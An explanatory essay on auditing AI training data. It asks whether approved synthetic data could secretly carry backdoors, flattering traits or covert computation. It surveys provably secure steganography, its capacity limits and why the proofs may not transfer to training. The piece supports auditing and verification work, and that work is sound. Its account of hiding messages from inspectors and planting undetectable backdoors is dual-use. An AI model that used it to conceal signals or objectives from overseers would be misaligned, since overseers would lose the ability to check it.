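# Could approved AI training data secretly carry an unapproved training objective?

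## What an auditor approves, and what could be hidden in it

In an audit of AI training material, someone other than the developer inspects the data and code that will produce a model. Laws in the European Union and California already require developers to disclose some information about their training data, and researchers working on international AI agreements want inspectors to see far more of it. The premise of such an audit is that a competent reader can tell from the data and code what the training will do.

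Suppose a developer sends an auditor a file of one million arithmetic exercises with worked solutions, plus a widely used training script, and declares that the run will make an existing language model better at arithmetic. The file is the declared dataset. The file, the script, its settings and the model's starting point together make up the declared workload. The auditor finds that the solutions are correct and that the script matches its public version. Do these checks show that the run will do only what the developer declared?

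### What happens in a training run

A language model takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. It computes these probabilities using its weights, often many billions of numbers, which training adjusts. The script draws a small group of exercises from the file (a batch), runs the model on them and computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the text. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the usual loss for that token is −ln p. This is close to zero when the model was nearly sure of the token, and about 6.9 when it gave the token a one-in-a-thousand chance.

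The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved a little. The script then takes a small step downhill:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the batch's loss

It repeats this for batch after batch, usually with refinements to the rule. A batch's gradient signal is the direction in which it moves the weights. Some choices, such as the order of the exercises, are random. A number called the random seed determines them, so anyone with the seed can reproduce them. A model trained from scratch starts from random weights. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, as in the arithmetic run.

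The loss in the script looks like a statement of purpose, but it is nearly empty. "Predict the next token" is the same instruction whether the file holds arithmetic, French novels or insults, and the data supplies everything else. Nor does the loss apply only to the answers. It covers the wording of each solution, the order of its steps and the choice of numbers, and a developer has a free hand in all of these. "7 + 5" and "5 + 7" are equally correct. One free choice of that sort per exercise comes to a million yes-or-no choices over the file, or 125,000 bytes, and an auditor who has verified every sum has learned nothing about them. (Whether a model in training would pick anything up from such choices is a separate matter, and an empirical one.)

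The loss measures only how well the model does on the arithmetic exercises. A great many settings of the weights would do equally well on them and yet behave differently when a user asks about politics or medicine. Which of those settings the run ends in depends on the starting weights and the batches used in training. It therefore helps to distinguish the loss function written in the code from the training objective, which is what the training in effect makes the model better at. The auditor can read the loss function in the script but has to infer the training objective.

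### Three suspicions, and a simpler fraud

One suspicion is that the data trains the model towards an undeclared goal. Suppose the worked solutions came from another model, whose makers had trained it to agree with whatever its users say. The solutions contain only arithmetic, but a model trained on them might still become more agreeable. Experiments on subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait of its teacher from data that never mentions the trait, give a reason to take this possibility seriously.

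The data could also install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays off until a particular input, the trigger, switches it on. After the arithmetic run, the model might add correctly except when an invoice carries one supplier's number, when it rounds in that supplier's favour. An auditor could test ten thousand ordinary sums and find no errors. Somebody might notice steering in ordinary use by asking the right question, but a person who doesn't know the trigger may see no sign of a backdoor. Researchers call both data poisoning, which means choosing or altering training data so that the trained model has a property nobody declared.

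The remaining suspicion concerns the computers more than the model. A training run consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and in principle the same multiplications might serve a second purpose. The developer would run the declared script on the declared data, while the chips also did part of the work of, say, training a second model that some agreement forbids. The arithmetic model could then be exactly what the developer promised, and tests on it would find nothing wrong because the undeclared product is separate from it.

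In each of these cases the auditor sees the real material. A developer who shows the auditor arithmetic and then trains on something else has made a false declaration. Catching that requires a different check, in which the auditor establishes that the recorded run used the declared data, for instance by re-running part of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between checking that a model came about as claimed and checking that the declared models, data and code have the required properties. It treats undeclared uses of computing as a further problem. Steering and backdoors violate the required properties. A second computation inside a declared run is harder to classify, because the declaration is accurate and the chips' time is fully accounted for on paper.

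The two kinds of check also depend on each other. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run as an unsolved problem. An auditor therefore cannot settle whether the declaration is false before examining the content.

### How much the auditor gets to see

What an auditor can find depends heavily on what the developer hands over. For the arithmetic run, the possibilities look like this.

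| The auditor holds | The auditor can | The auditor still cannot |
|---|---|---|
| A summary | Judge whether the description is complete and plausible | Read a single exercise |
| The data | Check every sum and look for odd statistical patterns | Know how the script will order, weight or alter the exercises |
| Data and code | Train a model of their own on the file | Compute the gradient signal for the developer's model |
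| Data, code, starting weights and seeds | Compute that gradient signal, and repeat the run up to small rounding differences between chips | Examine the model the developer actually delivers |
| All of these and the trained model | Compare the delivered weights with the repeated run, and question the model directly | Try every input that might be a trigger, or see from the model what else the chips computed |

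It matters whether an audit covers the starting weights and seeds as well as the data and code, because two models can respond differently to the same exercises. If an auditor trains a stand-in model and finds nothing, that result is evidence about the stand-in and may not hold for the real model. Repeating the whole run takes about as much computing as the original, which is more than most auditors have for the largest models.

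### Who asks for training data today

Existing rules mostly require developers to publish only a summary of their training data. The EU's AI Act has required this since 2 August 2025 for anyone who places a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the summary's form. It covers every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning. Developers list their large public datasets, describe other sources in general terms, and name the most heavily used web domains. They report the amount of data by choosing one of three ranges, which for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and above 10 trillion. They do not have to give the exact mix of sources.

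The summaries are mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, and a coarse description may be enough for that. The European Commission says its AI Office, which enforces these rules, will supervise the summaries "without performing a work-by-work assessment". Developers who do not comply risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

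A completed form shows how little an auditor learns this way. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), OpenAI ticks "more than 10 trillion tokens" and names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. OpenAI describes the sites it crawled by type. A million arithmetic exercises at a hundred tokens each would make up at most a thousandth of one percent of such a corpus, and an auditor couldn't tell from the form whether they were there. The entry on synthetic data (data generated by AI models) is more relevant to steering. OpenAI names its own GPT-5, o-series and GPT-4 models as sources, but does not name the "specialized internal and third-party models" that it says produced data for "targeted training objectives". Anyone worried that a teacher model's traits might pass to a student would want those names.

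Other summaries are often no better. In early December 2026, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker maintained by researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. It graded the GPT-5.2 summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. The French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative earned grades of A or better for some of their models, so the template leaves room for detail. In August, in AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the researchers complained that most developers who cited Common Crawl didn't say which version they had used, and that none had named the specific sites they crawled. Enforcement began that month, and the Commission's first formal requests included questions to more than 30 companies about copyright compliance, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs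 d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported.

Developers must also keep fuller technical documentation for the authorities. *Annex XI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says this must include where the data came from, how the developer filtered it, how many data points there are, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". The last item is the nearest the Act comes to requiring developers to disclose the training objective. But it requires only a description, so the developer in the arithmetic case could write "accuracy on arithmetic exercises". That would correctly describe the loss function even if the exercises also changed the model in other ways.

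The Act does provide for access to the data itself in some cases. Biometric systems that it classes as high-risk, such as some kinds of face recognition, can be approved by a notified body, which is an independent certifier. The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives the notified body full access to the training, validation and testing datasets where its task requires it. The body may see the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means. If the data fails to meet the requirements, the developer has to retrain the system before applying again. The notified body is the closest existing counterpart to the auditor in the example, but a recent amendment delayed the obligations for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

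For general-purpose models, the order of access is nearly reversed. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand source code, weights and access to the hosting infrastructure when it evaluates a model, up to the level of access the developer's own employees have. Training data is not on the list, although employee-level access might include it in practice. Some of the checks in the table need both the model and the data, but a regulator could have only the model and a notified body only the data.

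Outside Europe, the requirements are lighter or cover other things. California has required high-level dataset summaries since January 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that a court refused to suspend the law while xAI, the developer of the Grok models, challenges it. A Chinese technical document, available in translation as ETO's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, defines a "sampling qualified rate" as the percentage of samples that contain none of 31 listed safety risks. Calculating this rate requires inspecting the content, but each sample is judged separately, so the arithmetic file would score 100% with or without a hidden signal spread across the exercises.

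The most demanding inspections exist only as proposals, from people who want states to be able to verify limits on AI development. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that inspectors review the training data and all the code for training on monitored chips. He notes that outsiders typically do not verify even the filtering that developers already apply to their data. One possible rule he describes would cap computer code at 5% of a model's training tokens, to keep the model from becoming good at AI research, and inspectors would sort the data into code and non-code. Such a cap depends on data having the effect its appearance suggests, which is in doubt in the arithmetic case. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe re-running parts of declared workloads in a data centre that all parties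 trust, and estimate that the vast majority of the verification methods they survey need years of research before they could be used.

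## What provably secure steganography proves

A developer would be practising steganography if they used the free choices in the arithmetic file to hide a message so that an observer could not tell it was there. Encryption hides a message's content but not its existence, so an auditor who found encrypted text in the file would know to ask about it.

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed the standard puzzle of steganography in 1983. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but the warden reads every letter between them. If the warden finds anything that looks like a code, both go into solitary confinement, so they have to hide their plans in letters that look ordinary. People had faced this problem long before. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, mention postal censors in the Second World War who crossed out long strings of digits and sometimes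 deleted innocent-looking sentences at random, in case they carried hidden messages.

In an audit, the developer corresponds to Alice and the auditor to the warden. Bob's counterpart is less clear. The proofs assume that Bob shares a secret with Alice and is trying to read her message, but here the file goes into a training run, and whether training can act as a receiver is a separate question.

### Two definitions of an undetectable message

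"Looks ordinary" needs a precise meaning before anyone can prove things about it. Christian Cachin proposed one in 1998, using information theory. He treated ordinary documents, the covers, as random draws from a probability distribution C, and documents with hidden messages, the stegotexts, as draws from another distribution S. The relative entropy between the two (also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is

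D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) × log₂ [C(x) / S(x)]

where the sum runs over every possible document x and the result is in bits. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and large when documents that are common among covers are rare among stegotexts. In Cachin's sense, a method is ε-secure if the relative entropy is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, point out that perfect security defeats statistical tests and human readers alike. More computing power would not help the auditor either, since there is no difference to find.

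When ε is above zero, it limits how good any test can be. Write α for the test's false alarm rate and β for the share of stegotexts that it misses. A verdict of "flag" or "pass" cannot contain more evidence than the document it came from, and it follows that

α log₂ [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂ [(1 − α) / β] ≤ ε

If the auditor never accuses an honest developer, then α = 0. The first term is then zero and the second is log₂(1/β), so the bound becomes β ≥ 2^(−ε).

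For a single document with ε = 0.1, the auditor misses the message at least 93% of the time, since 2^(−0.1) is about 0.93. If the developer instead uses 10,000 independent documents, each with ε = 0.001, the miss rate for any one of them is at least 99.93%. But the leaks across the whole collection add up to 10 bits, and 2^(−10) is about 0.001, so the developer is guaranteed only a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping detection. Because this is a lower bound on the miss rate, the proof no longer rules out a test that catches the message the other 999 times, but it doesn't show that such a test exists.

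The leaks add up because the probability of a collection of independent documents is the product of their separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. If the documents depend on one another, the leaks still add up if each one is measured given the documents before it. For example, a coin that lands heads 51.9% of the time differs from a fair coin by about 0.001 bits per toss, and you learn practically nothing from a single toss. In 10,000 tosses, a fair coin gives about 5,000 heads, typically give or take 50, while the biased coin gives about 5,190. An auditor who flagged every coin with more than 5,116 heads would wrongly flag about 1% of fair coins and catch more than 90% of the biased ones.

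The coin test accepts a few false alarms, as most real audits would. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) uses a bound that covers this case. Under this bound, a test's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most √(ε × ln 2 / 2). That is 19 percentage points for ε = 0.1. For ε = 10, the formula gives more than 100 points, so it sets no limit. To keep the total at 0.1 over a million exercises, a developer could let each exercise leak only a ten-millionth of a bit, which is why there is interest in methods that leak no information at all.

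Cachin's definition allows for an auditor with unlimited computing power. Hopper and colleagues define security against an auditor with realistic limits, using a game. The auditor first draws as many ordinary documents as they like. They then get a second source, which is either the hiding program, running with a secret random key, or a supply of ordinary documents of the same length. They may choose the messages to hide, and they know everything about the program except the key. Finally, they guess which source they had. The auditor's advantage is the difference between the probability that they answer "hidden" when the source is the hiding program and the probability that they do so when it is not. The method is secure if every efficient auditor's advantage is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one over any power of the key's length as the key grows.

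This is a demanding standard. Even an auditor who has guessed exactly what the developer wants to hide cannot confirm that it is there.

Hopper and colleagues proved by reduction that some methods meet the standard. They showed how to turn any auditor who wins the game into a program that breaks a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose output no efficient program should be able to distinguish from random. They concluded that secure steganography exists if and only if one-way functions do. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography also needs them. A dataset reviewer is therefore unlikely to have a fast, reliable test for such a method, because having one would mean they had broken the cryptography it uses.

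### What the proofs assume

Both definitions compare stegotexts with a known source of ordinary documents. In Cachin's model everyone, including the auditor, knows the cover distribution exactly. Hopper and colleagues need only a way to draw samples from it, but the samples must be independent, and the user must be able to rewind the source and draw again from the same point. They call this sampler the weakest point of all their constructions. If it is a human being, they warn, the draws may not be independent, and "a real world Warden would use this to his advantage." For example, a teacher explaining the same sum for the fifth time will probably not write as they did the first time.

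The covers must also contain enough randomness. The 2002 proofs require every block of text to have more than one bit of min-entropy, which means that every possible continuation must have a probability below one half. After "7 + 5 =", nearly all the probability is on "12", so a block that short can't carry a hidden message. A longer block that allows some choice of wording might meet this requirement.

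The sender and receiver share a key that the auditor must not have. The guarantee covers only the text, so it offers no protection if the auditor finds the key or the hiding program on the developer's servers. Pang and Bai (2026) make a similar point about surveillance in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*. Their method conceals a message at the level of content, but monitors can still study metadata and behaviour.

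Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that the adversary in Cachin's model also doesn't see the sender's source of random numbers. An auditor could instead require the developer to declare the model, the prompts and the sampling program that produced the arithmetic solutions, and then choose the random seed. Apart from the effects of rounding differences between chips, only one file could result, and the auditor could regenerate part of it and compare. The proofs do not cover an auditor who can do this. The check works only for text that a declared model generates after the auditor has picked the seed, so it can't be used on web pages or on a file that the developer already has. The prompts could also still hide something.

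The last assumption is that a receiver has the key and runs a decoding program on the text. Undetectability doesn't strictly depend on the receiver, but the theorem is about communication, which requires someone or something that can extract the message.

### Perfect security is a coupling

For a long time, perfectly secure steganography was mainly of theoretical interest. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, observed that in the few known methods, the number of hidden bits per symbol fell towards zero as the cover grew longer. They proved that much higher rates are possible when the symbols of the cover are independent and all follow the same distribution, like repeated rolls of one die. Language doesn't meet this condition, because each word depends on the words before it.

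Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed the restriction with a theorem that holds for any cover distribution. It uses a coupling, which joins two random quantities without changing how either behaves on its own. For example, two fair coins could land independently, or some mechanism could make them always match. The second coin is fair in both cases, so someone who sees only that coin cannot tell whether the two are linked. But someone who knows about the mechanism can work out how the first coin landed from the second.

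In steganography, the two quantities are the cover text and the message, which the sender first encrypts so that it looks like uniformly random bits. The theorem is that an encoding procedure is perfectly secure if and only if a coupling of these two distributions induces it. A procedure induced by a coupling is perfectly secure because a coupling, by definition, leaves the distribution of the text unchanged. Conversely, any perfectly secure procedure, together with its random-looking input, defines a joint distribution whose marginals are the two original distributions, and such a joint distribution is a coupling.

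The "only if" half matters to an auditor because it rules out perfectly secure methods of any other type, which might have had a flaw of their own that a test could exploit. Perfect security is always possible, since any two distributions have at least one coupling, the independent one. But the independent coupling transmits nothing, so the remaining question for a given dataset is how much a perfectly hidden message could contain.

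A second theorem answers this in terms of entropy, the average of −log₂ p over the possible outcomes. Entropy measures unpredictability in bits: a fair coin has one bit and a certain outcome has none. If X is the encrypted message and S the stegotext, then the information that S carries about X is

I(X; S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X, S)

where H stands for entropy. The sender's message fixes H(X). Perfect security fixes H(S), because the stegotext must have the same distribution as the cover. Only the joint entropy H(X, S) is left to vary, so the coupling with the smallest joint entropy transmits the most. Finding that coupling exactly is NP-hard, which in practice means too slow for large problems, but fast approximations come within one bit of it. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) counts that bit as a weakness, since it causes a sustained loss of capacity.

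Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model (GPT-2), a speech model and an image model. The relative entropy they measured was no larger than the rounding error of the computer's arithmetic. It was consistently many orders of magnitude larger for two of the three earlier methods they compared, and larger for the third on realistic text, speech and images. They suggest that statistical steganalysis may have little value within Cachin's model. I would stress that this conclusion depends on how well that model fits the data in question.

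### Why language models made it practical

Nobody can write down the probability that a letter-writer will choose one word over another, which made the theory hard to apply in 2002. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. It can also sample from the same point in a text any number of times, as Hopper and colleagues wanted their sampler to do.

Model-generated text is also no longer suspicious in itself. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Provably Robust and Secure Steganography in Asymmetric Resource Scenario* that ordinary channels are now full of it. It is normal in training data too. For example, OpenAI's public summary for GPT-5.2 lists several of the company's own models as sources. If the developer of the arithmetic file openly declares that a model wrote the solutions, the cover distribution is that model's output, which the developer knows exactly.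 The assumption that the sender knows the cover distribution, which looked least realistic for prison letters, is therefore close to true for synthetic data.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 148 methods for hiding messages in text and describes a shift from heuristic to provable security. In 2021, Gabriel Kaptchuk and colleagues published Meteor, which Pang and Bai call the first practical provably secure method for language models. Discop followed in 2023, and SparSamp and Shimmer in 2025.

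"Provably secure" means different things for different methods. Yan and colleagues list Discop, SparSamp and the method of Yan and Murawaki as leaving the model's probabilities exactly unchanged at every step. They list Meteor as altering the probabilities, and measurements by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues show the same. Bai and colleagues nevertheless accept Meteor as computationally secure. They also believe that the method of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues is secure, but complain that its creators gave no rigorous proof of its security or correctness. The disagreement is partly about which definition to use. An auditor who reads that a method is provably secure should find out whether the proof covers all observers or only those with limited computing power. In practice it usually covers only those with limited computing power, because sender and receiver stretch a short key into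 a long stream of pseudorandom numbers.

### How much a dataset could hold

Pang and Bai compared several of these methods on three models of about 7 billion parameters each, with up to 800 tokens per text. The table gives hidden bits per token and, in brackets, the share of the text's entropy that each method used.

| Method | Mistral | Qwen2 | Llama3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discop (2023) | 0.41 (40%) | 0.74 (44%) | 0.34 (48%) |
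| Meteor (2021) | 0.60 (63%) | 0.96 (59%) | 0.36 (54%) |
| Shimmer (2025) | 0.64 (78%) | 1.15 (84%) | 0.57 (72%) |
| SparSamp (2025) | 0.81 (87%) | 1.36 (91%) | 0.63 (93%) |
| Pang and Bai (2026) | 0.79 (98%) | 1.60 (99%) | 0.67 (99%) |

These are the basic versions, and a variant of Discop reached 77% to 85%. The second decimal place needs some caution, because SparSamp's 0.81 bits per token on Mistral exceeds the 0.78 bits of entropy per token that Pang and Bai measured for the same texts, which is impossible as a long-run average. The trend is still clear. Yan and Murawaki also report using around 100% of the entropy, at speeds of up to 1,555 bits per second on GPT-2, so the newest methods have almost no room to improve.

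A perfectly secure method has to produce text with exactly the model's own distribution, and such text can't carry more hidden information than its entropy. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025) describes a slightly tighter limit. Different sequences of tokens can spell the same visible text, and a receiver who gets only the text can't always tell which sequence the sender used. The limit is therefore the entropy of the visible text, which may be lower than that of the tokens.

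Suppose a dataset has a million tokens and an average entropy of 0.8 bits per token. The most it could hide with perfect security is

1,000,000 × 0.8 = 800,000 bits = 100,000 bytes

or roughly 17,000 words of plain English. At a hundred tokens each, a million tokens is only 10,000 of the arithmetic exercises, a hundredth of the file. Worked arithmetic is probably more predictable than the general answers that Pang and Bai used, so the real ceiling may be well below this.

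The ceiling is also useful for checking published figures. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues write that their method could hide 225 kilobytes in 30 seconds of synthetic speech, but they presumably meant kilobits. They give the speech an entropy of 0.35 bits per token, so at their rate of 24,000 tokens a second the whole clip has about 252,000 bits of entropy, or 31 kilobytes.

An auditor could reduce the maximum length of a hidden message by asking for more predictable data. If the declared procedure always takes the model's most probable next token, each prompt has only one possible answer, so the entropy is zero and no message can be hidden with perfect security. But developers have reasons to want variety in their data, and any entropy above zero leaves room for small messages. At 0.8 bits per token, a 128-bit password fits into 160 tokens, or about two exercises.

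### Model text, human text and altered text

All these proofs compare a stegotext with the model's ordinary output. None of them shows that the text resembles what people write. Yan and Murawaki separate the two with an inequality, in which d is a statistical distance between two sources of text:

d(real text, stegotext) ≤ d(real text, model) + d(model, stegotext)

The provably secure methods reduce the last term to zero or close to it. The middle term depends on how good the language model is, and steganography doesn't reduce it. When the last term is exactly zero, a stegotext is as far from human writing as the model's innocent output is.

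So the strength of the guarantee depends on what the developer declares. If the developer says that teachers wrote the arithmetic solutions but a model did, an auditor who can recognise machine text can catch the false declaration, whether or not the text hides a message. Recognising machine text doesn't help when the developer truthfully declares that a particular model wrote the solutions, because data without a hidden message would look the same. Vague declarations, such as a mixture of web pages or text from unnamed "third-party models", fall between these cases. The developer can't be sure of matching the right distribution, and the auditor doesn't know what it is either. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that shifts in what counts as normal content would make anomalies harder to detect.

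Many of these messages are also fragile. In Cachin's model, the observer is passive and the text arrives unchanged. According to Bai and colleagues, most practical methods require the sender and receiver to run the same model on the same input, and if the prompt changes, the receiver computes different probabilities and can hardly recover the message. Even unaltered text can cause errors, since the receiver's software may split it into tokens differently. Yan and colleagues consider it an open challenge for a single method to preserve the model's distribution exactly, guarantee correct decoding and use little computation.

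However, a hidden message can be designed to survive some editing. Hopper and colleagues proved this for a warden who can make only limited changes, for instance to a small fraction of each document, although they thought their most general construction impractical. Bai and colleagues later demonstrated a method that tolerates random substitutions in a small part of the text and does not require the receiver to run the model.

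Hopper and colleagues point out that a warden with no limits can destroy any hidden message by replacing every document with a fresh draw from the same distribution, which leaves text that is statistically just as good. An auditor of synthetic data could try this without detecting anything first, by having the declared model write new solutions to the same exercises, with random numbers that the developer did not choose, and training on those instead. This would take as much computation as generating the data again. It would remove only what the developer had hidden in the choice among the model's possible answers, so a habit that runs through all of the model's answers would still be in the new solutions.

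## Why the proofs do not transfer directly to training data

A message hidden in the arithmetic file would not change the trained model just by being there. The training run would have to act on it, and the auditor would have to miss the result. The case for a provably hidden training objective therefore rests on four claims:

1. The declared dataset can contain a message that no efficient auditor can detect.
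2. The approved training code responds to that message.
3. The response makes the model better at something the developer did not declare.
4. An auditor who holds the same data, code and starting weights cannot see this happen.

The theorems on steganography support the claim that a developer can hide a message in the data, at least when the data is synthetic and comes from a declared model. They do not prove the claims further down the list, because the better the developer hides the message, the less an ordinary training run can learn from it.

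### The missing receiver

The proofs apply only to a receiver that has the key. In the language-model methods that Yan and colleagues survey, the receiver usually also needs the sender's model and prompt. A standard training script doesn't take any of these as input, so it can't be the receiver, Bob, as the definitions describe him.

However, gradient descent finds patterns that nobody specified, and a model with billions of weights might learn a regularity that no human reader would notice. Ruling out training as a receiver therefore requires a reason why it can't find this particular kind of pattern.

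### Training as a test for hidden messages

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the reason with quicksort, a common sorting program that can use random numbers. If quicksort took measurably longer with numbers from a pseudorandom generator than with truly random ones, anyone could tell the two apart by timing the program, and the generator would not be pseudorandom. Quicksort must therefore perform practically the same with both, even though its inventor never considered the generator.

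The general rule is a standard lemma in cryptography, which the university lecture notes *Indistinguishability and Pseudo-Randomness* call closure under efficient operations. If no efficient test can tell two sources apart, no efficient test can tell them apart after the same efficient procedure has processed both. Otherwise, running the procedure and then the test would be an efficient way to tell the original sources apart.

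Training is a procedure of this kind. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) formally defines an efficient training algorithm as one that runs in polynomial time, which means that its cost grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Let S be a dataset with a hidden message and C an honest dataset from the same source. Let T be any test of the finished model that does not use the key, such as checking whether the model agrees with a user's false statement. Then

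|Pr[T(Train(S)) = 1] − Pr[T(Train(C)) = 1]| ≤ δ

where δ is the largest advantage that any auditor could have against the steganography in the time it takes to train and test a model. Suppose δ is one in a million, and honest files produce a flattering model 10% of the time. Files with a hidden message then produce one between 9.9999% and 10.0001% of the time. If the difference were any larger, training a model and measuring its flattery would be a way to detect the message, which contradicts the proof that no efficient way exists. Nobody has to carry out this test. It is enough that somebody could.

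This is an inference from the definitions, not a published theorem about language models. It assumes that the code, the seed and the starting weights do not depend on the key, and that a training run is short enough to count as efficient by cryptographic standards. The second assumption is safe. Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights on the arithmetic file's 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. Even a run a million times larger would take far fewer operations than trying all of the roughly 3 × 10³⁸ possible values of a 128-bit key.

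The guarantee that Hopper and colleagues proved holds for any hidden message, even one the auditor chooses, so it covers a message that describes the undeclared objective in full. Without the key, a training run can't respond differently to a stegotext that hides "flatter the user" and one that hides "be blunt", because no efficient procedure can distinguish either one from ordinary data.

For perfectly secure methods the conclusion does not depend on computing power at all. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, uses the fact that applying the same function f to two random quantities cannot increase the relative entropy between them:

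D(f(C)‖f(S)) ≤ D(C‖S)

When the code, seed and starting weights are fixed, the dataset determines the trained weights, apart from small rounding differences. If the relative entropy between the distributions of covers and stegotexts is zero, models trained on stegotexts have the same distribution as models trained on covers. If it is 0.1 bits, the 19-point limit on an auditor's tests of the file also applies to tests of the trained model.

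Learning theorists often reason this way. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023) proves hardness by assuming that an efficient learner exists, training it on data built from either a pseudorandom or a random source, and checking the result. The combined procedure outputs 1 more than two thirds of the time in the pseudorandom case and less than one third of the time in the random case. If the source really is pseudorandom, no efficient procedure can tell the two cases apart this reliably, so the learner can't exist. *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (2022) applies the idea to model size, using tasks in which a short seed determines a long string that the learner needs. A learner with unlimited computing power could use far fewer parameters than the string's length, but an efficient learner can't exploit the regularity and needs about as many as if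 the string were truly random.

### Secret rules that training could and could not learn

The closest published theorem concerns backdoors. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a developer who wants a model to react to inputs that satisfy a secret rule. The developer conveys the rule only through the labels of the training examples, each of which shows the model either reacting or behaving normally.

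In the proof, a model is trained on the labelled examples, and its reaction to a new input serves as a prediction of the secret rule's label for that input. A training procedure that installs the rule has therefore learned it, so the developer can't install a rule in this way if no efficient learner can learn it. If the developer can install a rule, an auditor with equally many labelled examples can recover it by running the same procedure.

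Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of sixteen numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the developer multiplied each number by a secret weight, added up the results and divided by 1,024, and the list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the models were 86% to 94% accurate on new lists under the easy rule and 50% to 51% accurate under the hard one. Guessing would give 50% under either rule. Models trained to recover the rule from labelled examples, as an auditor might try to do, scored 85% to 93% on the easy rule and 48% to 51% on the hard one.

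The models that failed on the hard rule still classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly. They had memorised many of the answers without finding the rule. Any change to a dataset will change the trained weights a little, but for the response to amount to an undeclared objective, it has to affect the model's outputs on inputs that were not in the file.

The experiment does not closely resemble a real audit. Half of all lists were triggers, whereas a useful backdoor would react to very few inputs. With only sixteen numbers, the hard rule is difficult specifically for gradient-based training, and another algorithm might well solve it. The theorem also does not cover information that reaches the model by other routes, including training inputs that the developer has optimised using the secret. It concerns recovering a rule from examples of triggers, which an auditor may not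 have, and does not establish whether an auditor would notice a backdoor.

### Where the reply runs out

The inequality compares a file containing a hidden message with one without, both from the same source. If the declared source tends to flatter users, both files may pass on that tendency without any message or key. Security proofs do not cover this case, so they cannot support either the developer or the auditor.

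The inequality also covers only tests that don't use the key. A model could pass every test that someone without the key might devise and still contain something that a keyholder can find. For example, it might memorise enough of its training text for the keyholder to extract it and decode the message. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes a related effect in pre-trained language models, in which someone who knows a secret prompt can test whether particular training data influenced the model, with an exact false alarm rate.

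The backdoor in the invoice example is not provably hidden, because a test that includes the supplier's number would reveal it, even though the auditor has not thought of that test. If the trigger were instead a random 128-bit string, the auditor would have no realistic chance of finding it by trying strings. The definitions allow for such a backdoor, but they don't show that an ordinary training run on innocent-looking text would ever produce one.

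A developer might also put the key where the training run can use it. The starting weights of a large model can easily hold a 128-bit key, and the code or the random seed might also hold it. The training procedure then depends on the key, so the closure lemma no longer protects the auditor from a hidden response. But an auditor who has the entire declared workload also has the key, perhaps without recognising it, and can run the same training on this file and on honest files and compare the models. For an auditor who has only the data and the code, the file may be provably indistinguishable from an honest one, even though the developer's real run responds to it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* obtains one of its best-known results by tampering with the randomness of training, not the data.

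Finally, even if a test exists in theory, the auditor may not know about it or have enough computing power to run it. Suppose an auditor suspects flattery and wants a false alarm rate of 1%. They could train 99 models on honest files from the declared source, train one on the developer's file, and flag the file if its model flatters more than all the others. An honest file would be flagged by chance once in a hundred times. This is feasible for the arithmetic run, since a high-end chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would complete one run in about three hours and all hundred in twelve days. But if the file held 10 trillion tokens, each run would take the same chip 33 years, and all hundred would take 3,300 years. The auditor would also have to suspect flattery in particular, when the developer could have chosen any of countless other traits.

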